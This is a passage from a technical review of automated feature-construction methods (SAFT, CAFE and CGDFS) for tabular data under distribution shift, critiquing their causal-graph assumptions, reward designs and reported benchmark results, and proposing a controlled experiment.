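4. The decoder translates the final embedding into a new feature set, which may not be among the recorded ones.

The encoder treats the features as a network and links the 5% of pairs with the most similar values, so the embedding reflects how the features relate to one another. The system keeps nearly all the recorded sets because the evaluator must also learn from poor ones.

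### Three protections against shift

**Reweighting.** Suppose that most of the recorded sets with place of birth also contain the logarithm of weekly hours. The evaluator then can't tell which of the two raised the score. SAFT gives each recorded feature set n a weight r_n, chosen to make the dimensions of the embedding as unrelated as possible:

$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{i<j} \big\lVert \hat{C}^{\,r}_{ij} \big\rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n = N$$

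Here Ĉ is the weighted covariance between dimensions i and j after random non-linear functions are applied to them, so it can also detect non-linear relationships. The evaluator then trains on the weighted sets.

These weights apply to feature sets, whereas importance weighting applies to rows of data. All the recorded scores come from the training table, so if place of birth really does improve predictions in California, reweighting helps the evaluator learn that it does. Reweighting is meant to keep the evaluator from confusing one feature's contribution with another's, and it can't detect a feature whose contribution changes between populations.

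**Averaging over a flat region.** SAFT runs gradient ascent in cycles and averages the embeddings from the end of each cycle. The average should lie in the middle of a region with high scores. Suppose one feature set has a predicted score of 0.80 but its neighbours have 0.60. Another set and all its neighbours have 0.78. If a shift moves the whole landscape slightly, the first set may fall to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.78. Choosing the second set lowers the in-distribution score by 0.02, so this protection can involve a small trade-off.

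It assumes that a shift in the data acts like a small step in the embedding. But neighbours in the embedding are similar feature sets, which can all fail under the same shift. In the income example, sets that contain occupation, z and various useless columns all score well when s² is 1 and badly when it is 9.

**Normalisation.** SAFT rescales the training and test data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, constructs the features, and then reverses the scaling. Suppose education averages 12 years in training and 14 in the new population, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A person with 14 years of education is one standard deviation above the training average but average in the new population. Rescaling removes this difference, which helps if it is only a recording error. But if people in the new population are better educated, and education affects income in the same way everywhere,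 rescaling gives equally educated people from the two populations different values of a constructed feature. It is also unclear what reversing the scaling means for a column that did not exist before the scaling.

SAFT relies on the assumption that differences in mean and spread between the training and test data carry no information about the target. Ying and colleagues describe SAFT as using only training data, but it gives the test data a mean of 0, which requires computing the mean of the test rows. Competing methods that don't use the unlabelled test rows are therefore at a disadvantage.

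### SAFT's results

To create a shift, Ying and colleagues split each table by row order, with 80% of rows for training and 20% for testing. They kept a dataset if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found a difference between the two sets in at least one feature at the 95% level.

This is a weak requirement. In a table with 50 independent features and no shift, at least one feature would show a difference by chance about 92% of the time. In their largest table, with 50,000 rows, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points is enough to meet the requirement. Some of the 16 datasets may therefore contain hardly any shift.

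SAFT had the highest score on 12 datasets, tied for the highest on three and lost on one. The table shows six of them, with F1 for the two classification tasks (German Credit and SpectF) and 1-RAE for the rest.

| Dataset | GRFG | ELLM-FT | Best of ten rivals | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML 607 | 0.371 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.516 |
| OpenML 589 | 0.436 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.582 |
| German Credit | 0.647 | 0.701 | 0.723 | 0.743 |
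| SpectF | 0.728 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| OpenML 618 | 0.257 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| OpenML 620 | 0.495 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.545 |

The first two rows show SAFT's largest leads. On half the datasets, its lead over the best rival was 0.007 or less, and the results have no error bars. SpectF has only about 53 test examples, so one prediction changes the accuracy there by nearly 0.02.

Ying and colleagues removed one protection at a time from SAFT on six datasets. The score fell in all 18 comparisons, but they published the results only as bar charts, so it is hard to say how much each protection contributes. They also tried other downstream models on the red wine data. SAFT was best on four of the six models and tied on one. With nearest neighbors, it scored 0.556, compared with 0.629 for randomly generated features.

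All these scores come from the shifted test sets. Ying and colleagues report no in-distribution scores alongside them, so we can't tell from their results whether SAFT loses less under shift or predicts better everywhere. The ablations have the same limitation. Also scoring each feature set on held-out rows from the training part would settle the question with little extra work.

One example suggests that SAFT sometimes works by simplifying the table. On OpenML 616, it kept five of the original 50 features, added two new ones, and improved the downstream score by 29%. Most of that gain could come from dropping columns, so a fair baseline would be a feature selector limited to seven of the original columns.

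### CAFE's causal graph

CAFE begins by estimating which columns influence which others. Its default algorithm, NOTEARS, predicts every column, including the target, as a weighted sum of the others:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{2N}\lVert X - XW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big) - d = 0$$

X is the table, with N rows and d columns, and W holds the weight of each column in predicting each other column. The penalty λ pushes small weights to zero. W∘W contains the squared weights, and the trace adds up their products around every loop. The trace equals d only if no chain of nonzero weights leads from a column back to itself, so the constraint rules out circular causation.

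CAFE keeps the arrows whose weights exceed 0.1 in absolute value and sorts the features into three groups. Direct causes have an arrow to the target, and indirect causes reach it through at least one other feature. The third group contains all remaining features, including both effects of the target and unrelated columns. In large groups, CAFE keeps only the features with the highest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) with the target.

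The directions of the arrows can depend on the units of measurement. In the linear example, income and spending have variances of 2 and 3. An arrow from income to spending leaves a total squared error of 2 + 1 = 3, while the reverse arrow leaves 3 + 0.67 = 3.67, so NOTEARS finds the correct direction. If the table records spending per month instead of per year, the errors become 2.01 and 0.69, so NOTEARS reverses the arrow and CAFE treats spending as a direct cause of income. CAFE's penalty is too small to prevent this.

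*Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) reports that NOTEARS tends to point arrows towards columns with larger variances, and that the directions are partly random when the variances are about equal. Putting all columns on the same scale therefore doesn't solve the problem. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), NOTEARS performed excellently on raw simulated data and far worse after standardisation. Variances mostly increased along the arrows in the simulated data, but their order was close to random in a real protein dataset.

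Scale does not fully explain when such methods succeed. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) gives examples where they fail even though the variances increase along the arrows, and others where they could succeed with enough data even though the variances mostly do not increase that way.

Malarkkan and colleagues chose NOTEARS partly because it recovered graphs more accurately than three other algorithms on ten synthetic datasets. Synthetic data may make it look more accurate than it is, and they don't mention rescaling the columns first.

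### Three agents and their reward

In the second phase, one agent chooses a group of features, another chooses one of 15 operators, and a third chooses a partner group if the operator needs two inputs. CAFE then samples features from the chosen groups, constructs new ones, removes the least useful columns and trains the downstream model. The agents' reward is

$$R_t = R_{\text{perf}}\,(1 + \alpha\Psi) + \lambda_{\text{div}} H - \lambda_{\text{comp}}\, C$$

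R_perf is the change in the validation score relative to the baseline score, multiplied by 100 for an improvement and by 10 for a loss. Ψ is the average causal weight of the constructed features, with each feature counted in proportion to its importance in the model. Direct causes have a causal weight of 1.0, indirect causes 0.6 and other features 0.2. H is larger when the agents vary their choices, and α is 0.5. The table gives the first term of the reward for a change of 1%.

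| Constructed features | Score rises by 1% | Score falls by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All from direct causes | +1.50 | −0.15 |
| All from indirect causes | +1.30 | −0.13 |
| All from other features | +1.10 | −0.11 |

A feature set from the third group must improve the score about 1.4 times as much as one from direct causes to earn the same reward. When the score falls, Malarkkan and colleagues want smaller penalties for causal features, but the multiplier makes those penalties larger.

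The complexity penalty C is 0.001 times the number of constructed features plus 0.01 times their total depth, and its weight λ_comp is 0.001. Ten features of depth two therefore incur a weighted penalty of about 0.0002, compared with a reward of at least 1.10 for improving the score by 1%. A penalty this small can hardly make the features simpler. Malarkkan and colleagues found that removing it had mixed effects. Removing weak columns and capping the number of features probably do more to limit complexity.

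CAFE also limits extreme values. It takes roots and logarithms of absolute values, clips constructed features to the range from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000, and never divides by a number smaller than 10⁻⁸ in absolute value. A ratio can become enormous when a shift brings its denominator close to zero, so these limits could make CAFE more stable than a rival without them, for reasons unrelated to causality. According to the appendix, however, the implementation returns a missing value for the root of a negative number, so it is unclear which safeguards were active in the experiments.

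### A hint that the search can overrule

The graph affects which features CAFE tries and the reward it gets for them, but it excludes none of the three groups. CAFE starts with a 50% chance of sampling by causal role, 30% by mutual information and 20% at random. The causal share increases to 70% if the score has been rising and drops to 40% if it has been falling. At the end, CAFE returns the feature set with the highest validation score, whatever its causal weights.

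This design limits the damage from a wrong graph. Malarkkan and colleagues measured how the number of wrong arrows, compared with the true graph, affected CAFE's score:

| Wrong arrows | CAFE's score | Gain over random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 0.798 | 12.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 0.773 | 8.8% |
| 5 to 8 | 0.751 | 5.7% |
| More than 8 | 0.728 | 2.4% |

With a poor graph, the search loses most of the benefit but does no worse than one with random groups. The freedom that limits this loss also lets unstable features back in, because the final choice still depends on validation data from the training distribution.

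### The invariance argument

Malarkkan and colleagues support the preference for causes with a proposition. Let S be a feature set containing a subset S* that is sufficient for predicting Y in every population, such as all of Y's direct causes. If a transformation φ preserves the information in S*, then

$$P(Y \mid \phi(S)) = P'(Y \mid \phi(S))$$

where P and P′ are the distributions before and after the shift. They make three assumptions:

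- Each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise.
- The table includes every common cause of the variables in it.
- The distribution of each variable given its direct causes stays the same.

Variables without causes must be free to change, because if the third assumption also covered them, nothing could shift. The second assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. On data with hidden common causes, Malarkkan and colleagues report a score of 0.641 for CAFE and 0.668 for GRFG.

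The proposition holds if φ(S) contains exactly the information in S*, but it can fail if φ(S) also includes an effect of the target. Suppose that u in the income example is family size, recorded in its own column, and that spending is exactly Y + u. In a new population, family sizes vary more, so s² rises from 1 to 9. Income depends on occupation, and spending on income and family size, in the same way as before. Yet P(Y|X1, X2) changes, as it did in the original example, even though {X1, X2} contains the only direct cause of income.

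The version in the appendix requires even less. Its claim is that the average of Y given φ(S) is more stable when S contains at least one ancestor of the target, meaning a direct or indirect cause, than when S contains none. The same example contradicts this. The set {occupation, spending} contains an ancestor, but its best predictor changes. Family size alone contains no ancestor, and its best predictor is the average income for everyone both before and after the shift, which is perfectly stable but useless.

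Including a cause therefore doesn't protect a model from the unstable features included with it, and φ might even ignore the cause. Malarkkan and colleagues present these statements as motivation and say that CAFE's performance doesn't depend on the assumptions holding strictly. We therefore need experiments to determine whether its features are robust.

### CAFE without a shift

CAFE had the highest or joint highest score on 14 of the 15 datasets in its main benchmark. GRFG was slightly better on Boston housing prices, and ELLM-FT tied with CAFE on two others. The largest lead was 0.063, on white wine. About half of the leads were 0.010 or less, while CAFE's scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across random seeds. The small leads mean little individually, but a paired test across the datasets favored CAFE over both GRFG (p < 0.001) and ELLM-FT (p = 0.003).

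Malarkkan and colleagues also compared CAFE with OpenFE in a separate test. OpenFE won on two datasets, German Credit and OpenML 620, so CAFE's lead is less complete than it appears in the main benchmark. Some of CAFE's wins over OpenFE are also suspiciously large. On red wine, the original columns scored 0.377, OpenFE 0.379 and CAFE 0.706. Random transformations scored 0.599 on red wine in the main benchmark, and they are unlikely to improve on the original columns by that much. The two comparisons may have used different versions of F1, such as macro-F1 in one and an average weighted by class size in the other.

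The experiment most relevant to the causal graph replaces CAFE's groups with random groups of the same sizes. The agents, reward and downstream model stay the same, so any difference must come from how the features are grouped. Compared with random groups, grouping by correlation with the target raised the score by 2–6%, and causal grouping raised it by 5–12%. The paper reports these as ranges over several datasets, without results for each one.

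The control shows that CAFE's grouping contains useful information, but not that the information is causal. NOTEARS estimates how much each feature contributes when the others are already in the model, whereas a simple correlation ignores the other features. CAFE's groups could therefore help the search avoid redundant features even if many arrows in the causal graph point the wrong way. Grouping features by their weights in an ordinary sparse regression on the target would test this explanation.

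Replacing NOTEARS with DAGMA, a faster algorithm for learning graphs, gives a more puzzling result:

| Dataset | GRFG | CAFE with NOTEARS | CAFE with DAGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVMGuide3 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| Messidor | 0.757 | 0.774 | 0.724 |
| Ionosphere | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.943 |
| White wine | 0.685 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| Boston housing | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.648 |
| Airfoil | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.773 |
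| OpenML 607 | 0.680 | 0.793 | 0.658 |
| OpenML 620 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.689 |

With DAGMA's graph, CAFE scored below GRFG, which uses no causal graph, on seven of the eight datasets. The true graphs for these datasets are unknown, so the comparison can't show that DAGMA's were worse, though Malarkkan and colleagues take the drop as evidence that better graphs lead to better features. On OpenML 607 the drop was 17%, more than they report for replacing causal groups with random ones. CAFE's advantage seems to depend on something specific to NOTEARS, which may or may not be the accuracy of its causal arrows.

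None of these comparisons involves a deliberate shift, so they leave open whether the graph also improves robustness.

### Putting the trade-off into the objective

Neither SAFT nor CAFE has a setting that directly exchanges average accuracy for stability. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, present a system with such a setting, called CGDFS. It selects existing columns and constructs no new ones, but the same objective could guide a search for constructed features. For a selection s, CGDFS minimises

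$$U(s) = \bar{\ell}(s) + \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\text{Var}_e\big(\ell_e(s)\big)$$

Here ℓ_e(s) is the loss in environment e, such as one region, and ℓ̄(s) is the average over the environments. The variance is large if the selection works much better in some environments than in others, and λ_var (0.1 by default) sets the weight of this variance.

CGDFS first collects up to 500 candidate selections from simpler methods, favoring features that invariant causal prediction rates as stable. It then trains a diffusion model to generate similar selections from random noise. Ten separate searches start from random selections, guided by both the diffusion model and the objective, with some noise added at each step. The final set contains the features that appear most often in the search results.

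CGDFS trains a separate predictor in each environment, which weakens the objective. Suppose a feature equals the target in one environment and the negative of the target in the other. Each predictor is perfect in its own environment, so the average loss and the variance are both 0, but no single linear predictor using that feature predicts well in both. The variance reflects differences in how hard the environments are to predict, but it can stay low when the relation between the features and the target changes.

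In the income example, with s² = 1 in one environment and 9 in the other, occupation alone gives an error of 1.00 in both. Separately trained predictors that use both features give errors of 0.50 and 0.90, with an average of 0.70 and a variance of 0.04. Occupation alone scores better on the objective only if λ_var exceeds 7.5. The largest value in the published experiments was 0.5, so at these settings the average loss largely determines the choice.

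Malarkkan and colleagues tested CGDFS on 12 datasets with artificially created environments, using simple linear models and the same number of features for each method. CGDFS had the best average performance on all 12. It led the next best method in macro-F1 by 0.013 to 0.032 on four of the six classification datasets, and by about 0.14 and 0.15 on the other two. They report averages and variation across the test environments, but not separate in-distribution scores.

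In their ablations, guidance from invariant causal prediction improved stability but reduced accuracy on one dataset, OpenML 618. The full system had a mean squared error of 22.9 with a standard deviation of 1.13 across environments. Without the guidance, the error was 20.3 and the standard deviation 1.73. Even in an environment one standard deviation worse than its average, the version without guidance would have an error of about 22.0, still below the full system's average. The added stability therefore didn't make up for the lost accuracy on this dataset, although the same guidance improved both on the other three datasets in the ablation. The size of the variation is uncertain, since another of their tables gives a standard deviation of 4.13 for the full system on OpenML 618.

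## CAFE's results split into in-distribution and out-of-distribution parts

Malarkkan and colleagues tested CAFE under two kinds of shift. In one, they added random noise to the features of the test rows. In the other, they trained on census data from one state or year and tested on another. They base their conclusion about the in-distribution cost on the first kind:

| Method | ID score | OOD score | Relative drop |
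|---|---|---|---|
| GRFG | 0.734 ± 0.038 | 0.528 ± 0.067 | 28.1% |
| ELLM-FT | 0.741 ± 0.035 | 0.503 ± 0.072 | 32.1% |
| CAFE | 0.773 ± 0.032 | 0.718 ± 0.044 | 7.1% |

CAFE scores higher than the other two methods on both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Malarkkan and colleagues conclude that causal guidance improves both accuracy and robustness, and that CAFE's robustness does not come from underfitting.

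### Where CAFE's lead comes from

The two-term identity splits CAFE's out-of-distribution lead into a higher starting score and a smaller loss:

$$\text{over GRFG:}\quad 0.190 = 0.039 + 0.151 \qquad\qquad \text{over ELLM-FT:}\quad 0.215 = 0.032 + 0.183$$

About four fifths of CAFE's lead over GRFG comes from its smaller drop in score under distribution shift. CAFE also scores higher than both rivals in distribution, so a low starting score can't explain the smaller drop. Taken at face value, these numbers support the paper's claim about underfitting.

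The comparison has no row for the original columns, which an analyst could use without any feature search. A separate experiment gives their in-distribution score. It covers four downstream models, including a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a curved boundary:

| Features | XGBoost | Random forest | Linear model | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original columns | 0.682 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.648 |
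| GRFG | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.627 | 0.691 |
| ELLM-FT | 0.741 | 0.725 | 0.634 | 0.698 |
| CAFE | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.724 |

The XGBoost column matches the ID scores in the first table, so the two experiments probably use the same data. If they do, CAFE scores higher on noisy data (0.718) than the original columns do on clean data (0.682). The original columns could then match CAFE on noisy data only if noise raised their score.

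We still don't know whether CAFE loses less than the original columns. If the original columns lost under 0.055, their gap would be smaller than CAFE's. If they lost under 0.154, they would beat GRFG on noisy data, which would mean that using GRFG's constructed features was worse than using none.

### Numbers that do not match

The first table omits the noise intensity. Malarkkan and colleagues used three intensities and reported the drops for each elsewhere. The values in the last three columns below are approximate because they were calculated by applying those drops to the ID scores in the first table.

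| Noise | CAFE's drop | ELLM-FT's drop | CAFE's OOD lead | From higher ID score | From smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.1% | 11.7% | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Medium | 12.8% | 29.4% | 0.151 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| High | 22.1% | 54.3% | 0.264 | 0.032 | 0.232 |
| First table | 7.1% | 32.1% | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.183 |

No single noise intensity matches the drops in the first table. CAFE's 7.1% drop is between its drops at low and medium noise, while ELLM-FT's 32.1% is between its drops at medium and high noise. Averaging the three intensities gives 31.8% for ELLM-FT, close to the published 32.1%, but 13.0% for CAFE, nearly twice the published 7.1%. A different choice of datasets or a different way of averaging might explain the mismatch.

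The discrepancy changes the size of CAFE's lead over GRFG, but CAFE stays ahead either way. With a drop of 13.0%, CAFE's OOD score would be about 0.67 and its lead would be about 0.145 instead of 0.190. Most of that lead would still come from the smaller gap.

Malarkkan and colleagues' headline claim is that CAFE degrades roughly three to four times less than its strongest rivals. Based on the drops at each intensity, it degrades 2.3 to 2.9 times less than ELLM-FT. In a parallel test with label shift, CAFE lost 7.3%, 18.2% and 31.4% at the three intensities and ELLM-FT lost 14.8%, 32.6% and 49.7%, a ratio of only 1.6 to 2.0.

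The in-distribution scores don't match the main benchmark either. Averaged over the benchmark's 15 datasets, CAFE scores 0.796, ELLM-FT 0.782 and GRFG 0.755. CAFE leads GRFG by about 0.04 in both the benchmark and the first table, but its lead over ELLM-FT is 0.015 in the benchmark and 0.032 in the table.

The paper's history may explain part of this. The current version, dated October 27, 2026, uses five random seeds. An earlier version has the same ID and OOD scores in its comparison, but its checklist lists only one seed. Malarkkan and colleagues may have carried the comparison over without rerunning it under the new protocol. CAFE's ID score is the highest in both sets of results, so the evidence against underfitting holds whichever set is right.

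### What the noise test measures

For a value X in column j with standard deviation σ_j, the perturbed value is one of

$$X' = X\,(1 + \gamma\,\varepsilon) \qquad \text{or} \qquad X' = X + \gamma\,\sigma_j\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and γ is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The labels stay as they were. Malarkkan and colleagues describe this as a covariate shift that preserves the causal mechanisms.

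Yet the relation between the label and the model's input features does change. In the income example, suppose we add noise with γ = 0.5 to X1, the typical income in a person's occupation. The average income among people with a recorded X1 of 1 then falls from 1 to 0.8, because the noise has pushed some lower true values up to 1. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is a conditional shift. It is more like a hospital's instruments becoming less precise than its patients changing.

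To create a pure covariate shift, we would have to generate new labels from the perturbed features. That is easy in a simulation, but nobody knows what a real person would have earned in a slightly different occupation.

Malarkkan and colleagues check whether the distribution of Y given its causes stays roughly the same by requiring a KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of less than 0.1. In the income example, the KL divergence at the highest intensity is about 0.025 when computed from the noisy column. A check on the columns given to the model could therefore pass even though the average income fell from 1 to 0.8.

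The noise also affects causes and effects of the target alike, which makes it a poor test of causal guidance. With additive noise at γ = 0.5, the errors in the income example are as follows:

| Predictor | Clean test rows | Noisy test rows | s² = 9, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation alone | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Occupation and spending | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

Noise raises both errors by 0.25, so avoiding the effect of income doesn't help. Only the change in s², which weakens the link between income and spending, favors the causal predictor. CAFE's advantage under noise could therefore have little to do with causes.

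The form of the constructed features is another possible source. Trees use only the order of the values in a column, so the cube of a column is no more sensitive to noise than the column itself, but the sine is far more sensitive. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of 12, even the low noise level typically moves a value by about 1.2 hours. A move from 40 to 41.2 hours changes the sine from 0.75 to −0.35.

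Ratios have a similar problem when the denominator is near zero, because a little noise can reverse the denominator's sign. CAFE's library contains sines, cosines, reciprocals and ratios. A search that happened to use fewer of these operators would look more robust in this test, whether or not it had a causal graph. Counting the operators in each method's final features would be an easy way to check this.

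The benchmark tables store categories as whole numbers, so noise can turn category 4 into 4.3 or 5.1. Multiplicative noise changes large codes more than small ones, although the numbering is usually arbitrary. If the noise applies to these columns, part of the measured loss comes from changes that would not occur in real data.

A stable explanation, like a small shift gap, is informative only alongside an accuracy score. Malarkkan and colleagues measured how much noise changes a model's SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. CAFE's values varied 58.6% less than GRFG's on average, and 90.8% less on the Amazon Employee dataset. But a constant predictor's SHAP values are all zero, and therefore perfectly stable. The Amazon columns are also codes for things such as managers and job roles, so stability under noise there is weak evidence of stable mechanisms.

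### Three census shifts

The census tests are more realistic because the people, features and labels in the test data are all real. Malarkkan and colleagues trained on data from California and tested on data from Ohio and Texas. They also trained on 2014 data and tested on 2018 data. CAFE retained 91.4% to 95.2% of its ID score. The table splits CAFE's lead over the original columns the same way as before.

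| Shift | Difference in ID score | Difference in gap | Difference in OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Ohio | −0.012 | +0.061 | +0.049 |
| California → Texas | −0.005 | +0.104 | +0.099 |
| 2014 → 2018 | +0.101 | +0.023 | +0.124 |

In the two geographic shifts, CAFE scores slightly lower than the original columns in California and clearly higher in the other state. These results are consistent with a small, worthwhile trade-off. A search that avoided patterns specific to California could produce them, but so could other changes to the features.

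The result is different for the shift over time, where about four fifths of CAFE's lead in 2018 already existed in 2014. The lead therefore comes mainly from a better model, and greater robustness adds only 0.023 to it.

The paper's claim that CAFE improves both accuracy and robustness holds for one of the three census shifts when compared with using the original columns. The census results have no error bars, but the standard deviation in the main benchmark is about 0.02. By that measure, the losses in the other two shifts could be due to chance, while the gains of 0.061 and 0.104 probably are not.

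#### How plausible is the baseline?

CAFE's gains depend just as much on the baseline, and the original columns do surprisingly badly here. CAFE loses some macro-F1 in Texas, and the original columns lose 0.104 more than CAFE does, so their total loss must be greater than 0.104.

Published results on predicting income suggest a much smaller loss. Gardner and colleagues found that tuned trees lost only 1.25 points of accuracy on TableShift's Income task. In WhyShift, the loss was 10.3 points even for models trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico.

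These studies measured accuracy, while the CAFE results use macro-F1, which can fall further when the label proportions change. The tasks and training samples may differ too. Malarkkan and colleagues also used XGBoost's default settings, which could make results on the original columns less stable than they would be after tuning. Any of these could explain part of the difference, so the baseline is worth checking before attributing the whole gain to CAFE.

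CAFE lost between 4.8% and 8.6% of its score, whereas a loss of 1.25 points on the TableShift task is a relative drop of less than 2%. An ordinary tuned model might therefore be as stable as CAFE on some of these shifts.

The ID gain of 0.101 in 2014 is also hard to explain. Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned tree ensembles come close to the lowest error possible with the features in their census tasks. If they are right, no function of the same columns can improve accuracy much. Macro-F1 has more room to improve, because a model can raise it by predicting the rarer class more often, even if its accuracy stays the same. But CAFE had no such advantage over the original columns in California. One possible explanation is that the baseline in the 2014 test was unusually weak. Reporting accuracy and ROC-AUC as well would help to explain the gain.

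#### GRFG's collapse

GRFG scores between 0.37 and 0.39 on the census data under shift. Malarkkan and colleagues write that it scores below the original columns in two of the three shifts, but their detailed results show that it does so in all three. They take GRFG's lower scores as evidence that features built on correlations can harm predictions on new data.

Scores this low suggest instead that GRFG broke down, probably by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. Given the national label proportions from Ding and colleagues, a constant predictor has a macro-F1 of about 0.39 on the income task and 0.36 on a similar employment task. Tossing a coin for each person gives about 0.49 on both. A model that kept even a little of what it had learned, and still predicted both classes reasonably often, should score above 0.49.

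Fragile features could cause this, for example if a ratio takes extreme values in the new state. So could a processing error, such as a constructed column that is missing throughout the test data. The recall for each class would show whether GRFG predicted only one class, and inspecting the constructed columns would probably show why. Until someone checks, the original columns are a better baseline than GRFG for judging CAFE on census data.

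### Where CAFE falls behind

Malarkkan and colleagues also report five conditions under which another method beat CAFE:

| Condition | CAFE | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than rows | 0.612 | 0.635 (GRFG) | −0.023 |
| Few causal links | 0.687 | 0.694 (ELLM-FT) | −0.007 |
| Non-linear relationships | 0.723 | 0.734 (AutoFeat) | −0.011 |
| Hidden common causes | 0.641 | 0.668 (GRFG) | −0.027 |
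| Relationships that change over time | 0.658 | 0.671 (ELLM-FT) | −0.013 |

The differences are all smaller than the standard deviations of the scores, which range from about 0.025 to 0.045. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAFE because it uses the best of several rivals, picked after seeing the results, and part of that rival's lead will often be luck.

The largest differences occur where the graph should be least reliable. When a dataset has more features than rows, NOTEARS has too little data to estimate the graph's links. Hidden common causes should also make the graph less reliable because they violate one of CAFE's assumptions.

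However, a separate experiment on hidden confounding in the same paper is more favorable to CAFE, so it is unclear whether CAFE or GRFG does better when some causes are hidden. This uncertainty matters for the census results because the tables don't record influences such as local wage levels.

Non-linear relationships may be easier to handle. When Malarkkan and colleagues replaced NOTEARS with a neural-network version on three synthetic datasets, CAFE's scores rose by 0.026 to 0.037, but estimating the graph took about three times as long. These scores were also measured without a deliberate shift.

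### What produced the smaller gap

If CAFE really does lose less than other searches, the causal graph is only one candidate explanation. The published ablations don't settle the question because they report only unshifted scores:

- Grouping features by correlation instead of by causal role lowered the score by 8.0% on white wine and 3.0% on Boston housing.
- Removing the causal bonus from the reward lowered scores by 1.5% to 2.8%.
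- Removing the reward for varied choices lowered the score on white wine by 7.2%.

On white wine, the reward for variety contributed almost as much as the causal groups. All three changes lowered the in-distribution score, but any of them could have widened the shift gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

Malarkkan and colleagues show that CAFE relies more than the other methods on features it classifies as causal. In an earlier version of the paper, they rated this reliance from 0 to 1 and gave CAFE 0.73, GRFG 0.31 and ELLM-FT 0.28. But if the ratings use CAFE's own graph, they mainly show that the search follows its guidance. They don't show that the features are causes or that using them reduces the loss.

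The evidence on reduced expressivity is weaker than the evidence on underfitting. In the earlier version, CAFE's features also score higher than GRFG's on compactness (0.47 compared with 0.23), defined as the share of generated features that a method keeps. By this definition, a search that keeps 47 of 100 features scores higher than one that keeps 10 of 50 (0.47 compared with 0.20), even though the second feature set is smaller. The measure can't show whether CAFE's feature sets are small, let alone whether their size makes them robust.

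CAFE's safeguards against extreme values could also affect the results, especially in the noise tests. If a column contains small positive numbers, noise makes some of them negative, and their square roots and logarithms are undefined unless the search takes absolute values first. It is unclear which safeguards were active, so a reader can't tell how much they contributed.

### The missing experiment

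To find out where CAFE's robustness comes from, someone would need to run several versions of the search under the same shifts and record both scores for each:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Original columns, tuned XGBoost | Whether constructing features helps at all |
| Original columns, stronger regularisation | Whether an ordinary method can reach the same pair of scores |
| Full CAFE | The reference for the versions below |
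| CAFE with random groups of the same sizes | Whether the graph matters |
| CAFE with groups based on a sparse regression | Whether the direction of the arrows matters |
| CAFE without safeguards | Whether handling of extreme values matters |
| GRFG with CAFE's safeguards and its limits on the number and depth of features | Whether simpler, safer features are enough |

The random groups should also determine the causal bonus in the reward. Otherwise the graph would still influence the search through the reward.

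The three census shifts would be a good start, along with a pair known for strong conditional shift, such as California and Puerto Rico. All versions should use the same rows and number of tuning trials, and should select features and settings using only data from the training population. A reference model trained on each target population would show how much of the loss is avoidable. ROC-AUC and per-class recall would reveal a collapse like GRFG's.

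The most informative comparison is between full CAFE and the version with random groups. Suppose full CAFE's accuracy falls from 0.77 to 0.72 under a shift. If the random version falls from 0.72 to 0.67, the graph makes the model more accurate both in-distribution and under the shift, but no more robust. If the random version falls from 0.72 to 0.52, the graph prevents most of the loss. If it falls from 0.78 to 0.67, the graph improves robustness but slightly lowers in-distribution accuracy.

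The GRFG result would help show whether reduced expressivity explains CAFE's smaller gap. If GRFG's gap shrinks to about the size of CAFE's, an analyst could get the same stability without a causal graph, and GRFG's ID score would show whether the limits on expressivity reduce accuracy.

Five seeds per version would be enough to detect the larger effects. With a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.013. That is small enough to detect a difference of 0.061, but not a drop of 0.012 like the one in the Ohio test. A difference of that size would need about 22 seeds per version to reach two standard errors.

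All the evidence discussed here on CAFE under distribution shift comes from its developers. Their code is public, so another group could run this experiment, starting with the census baselines.
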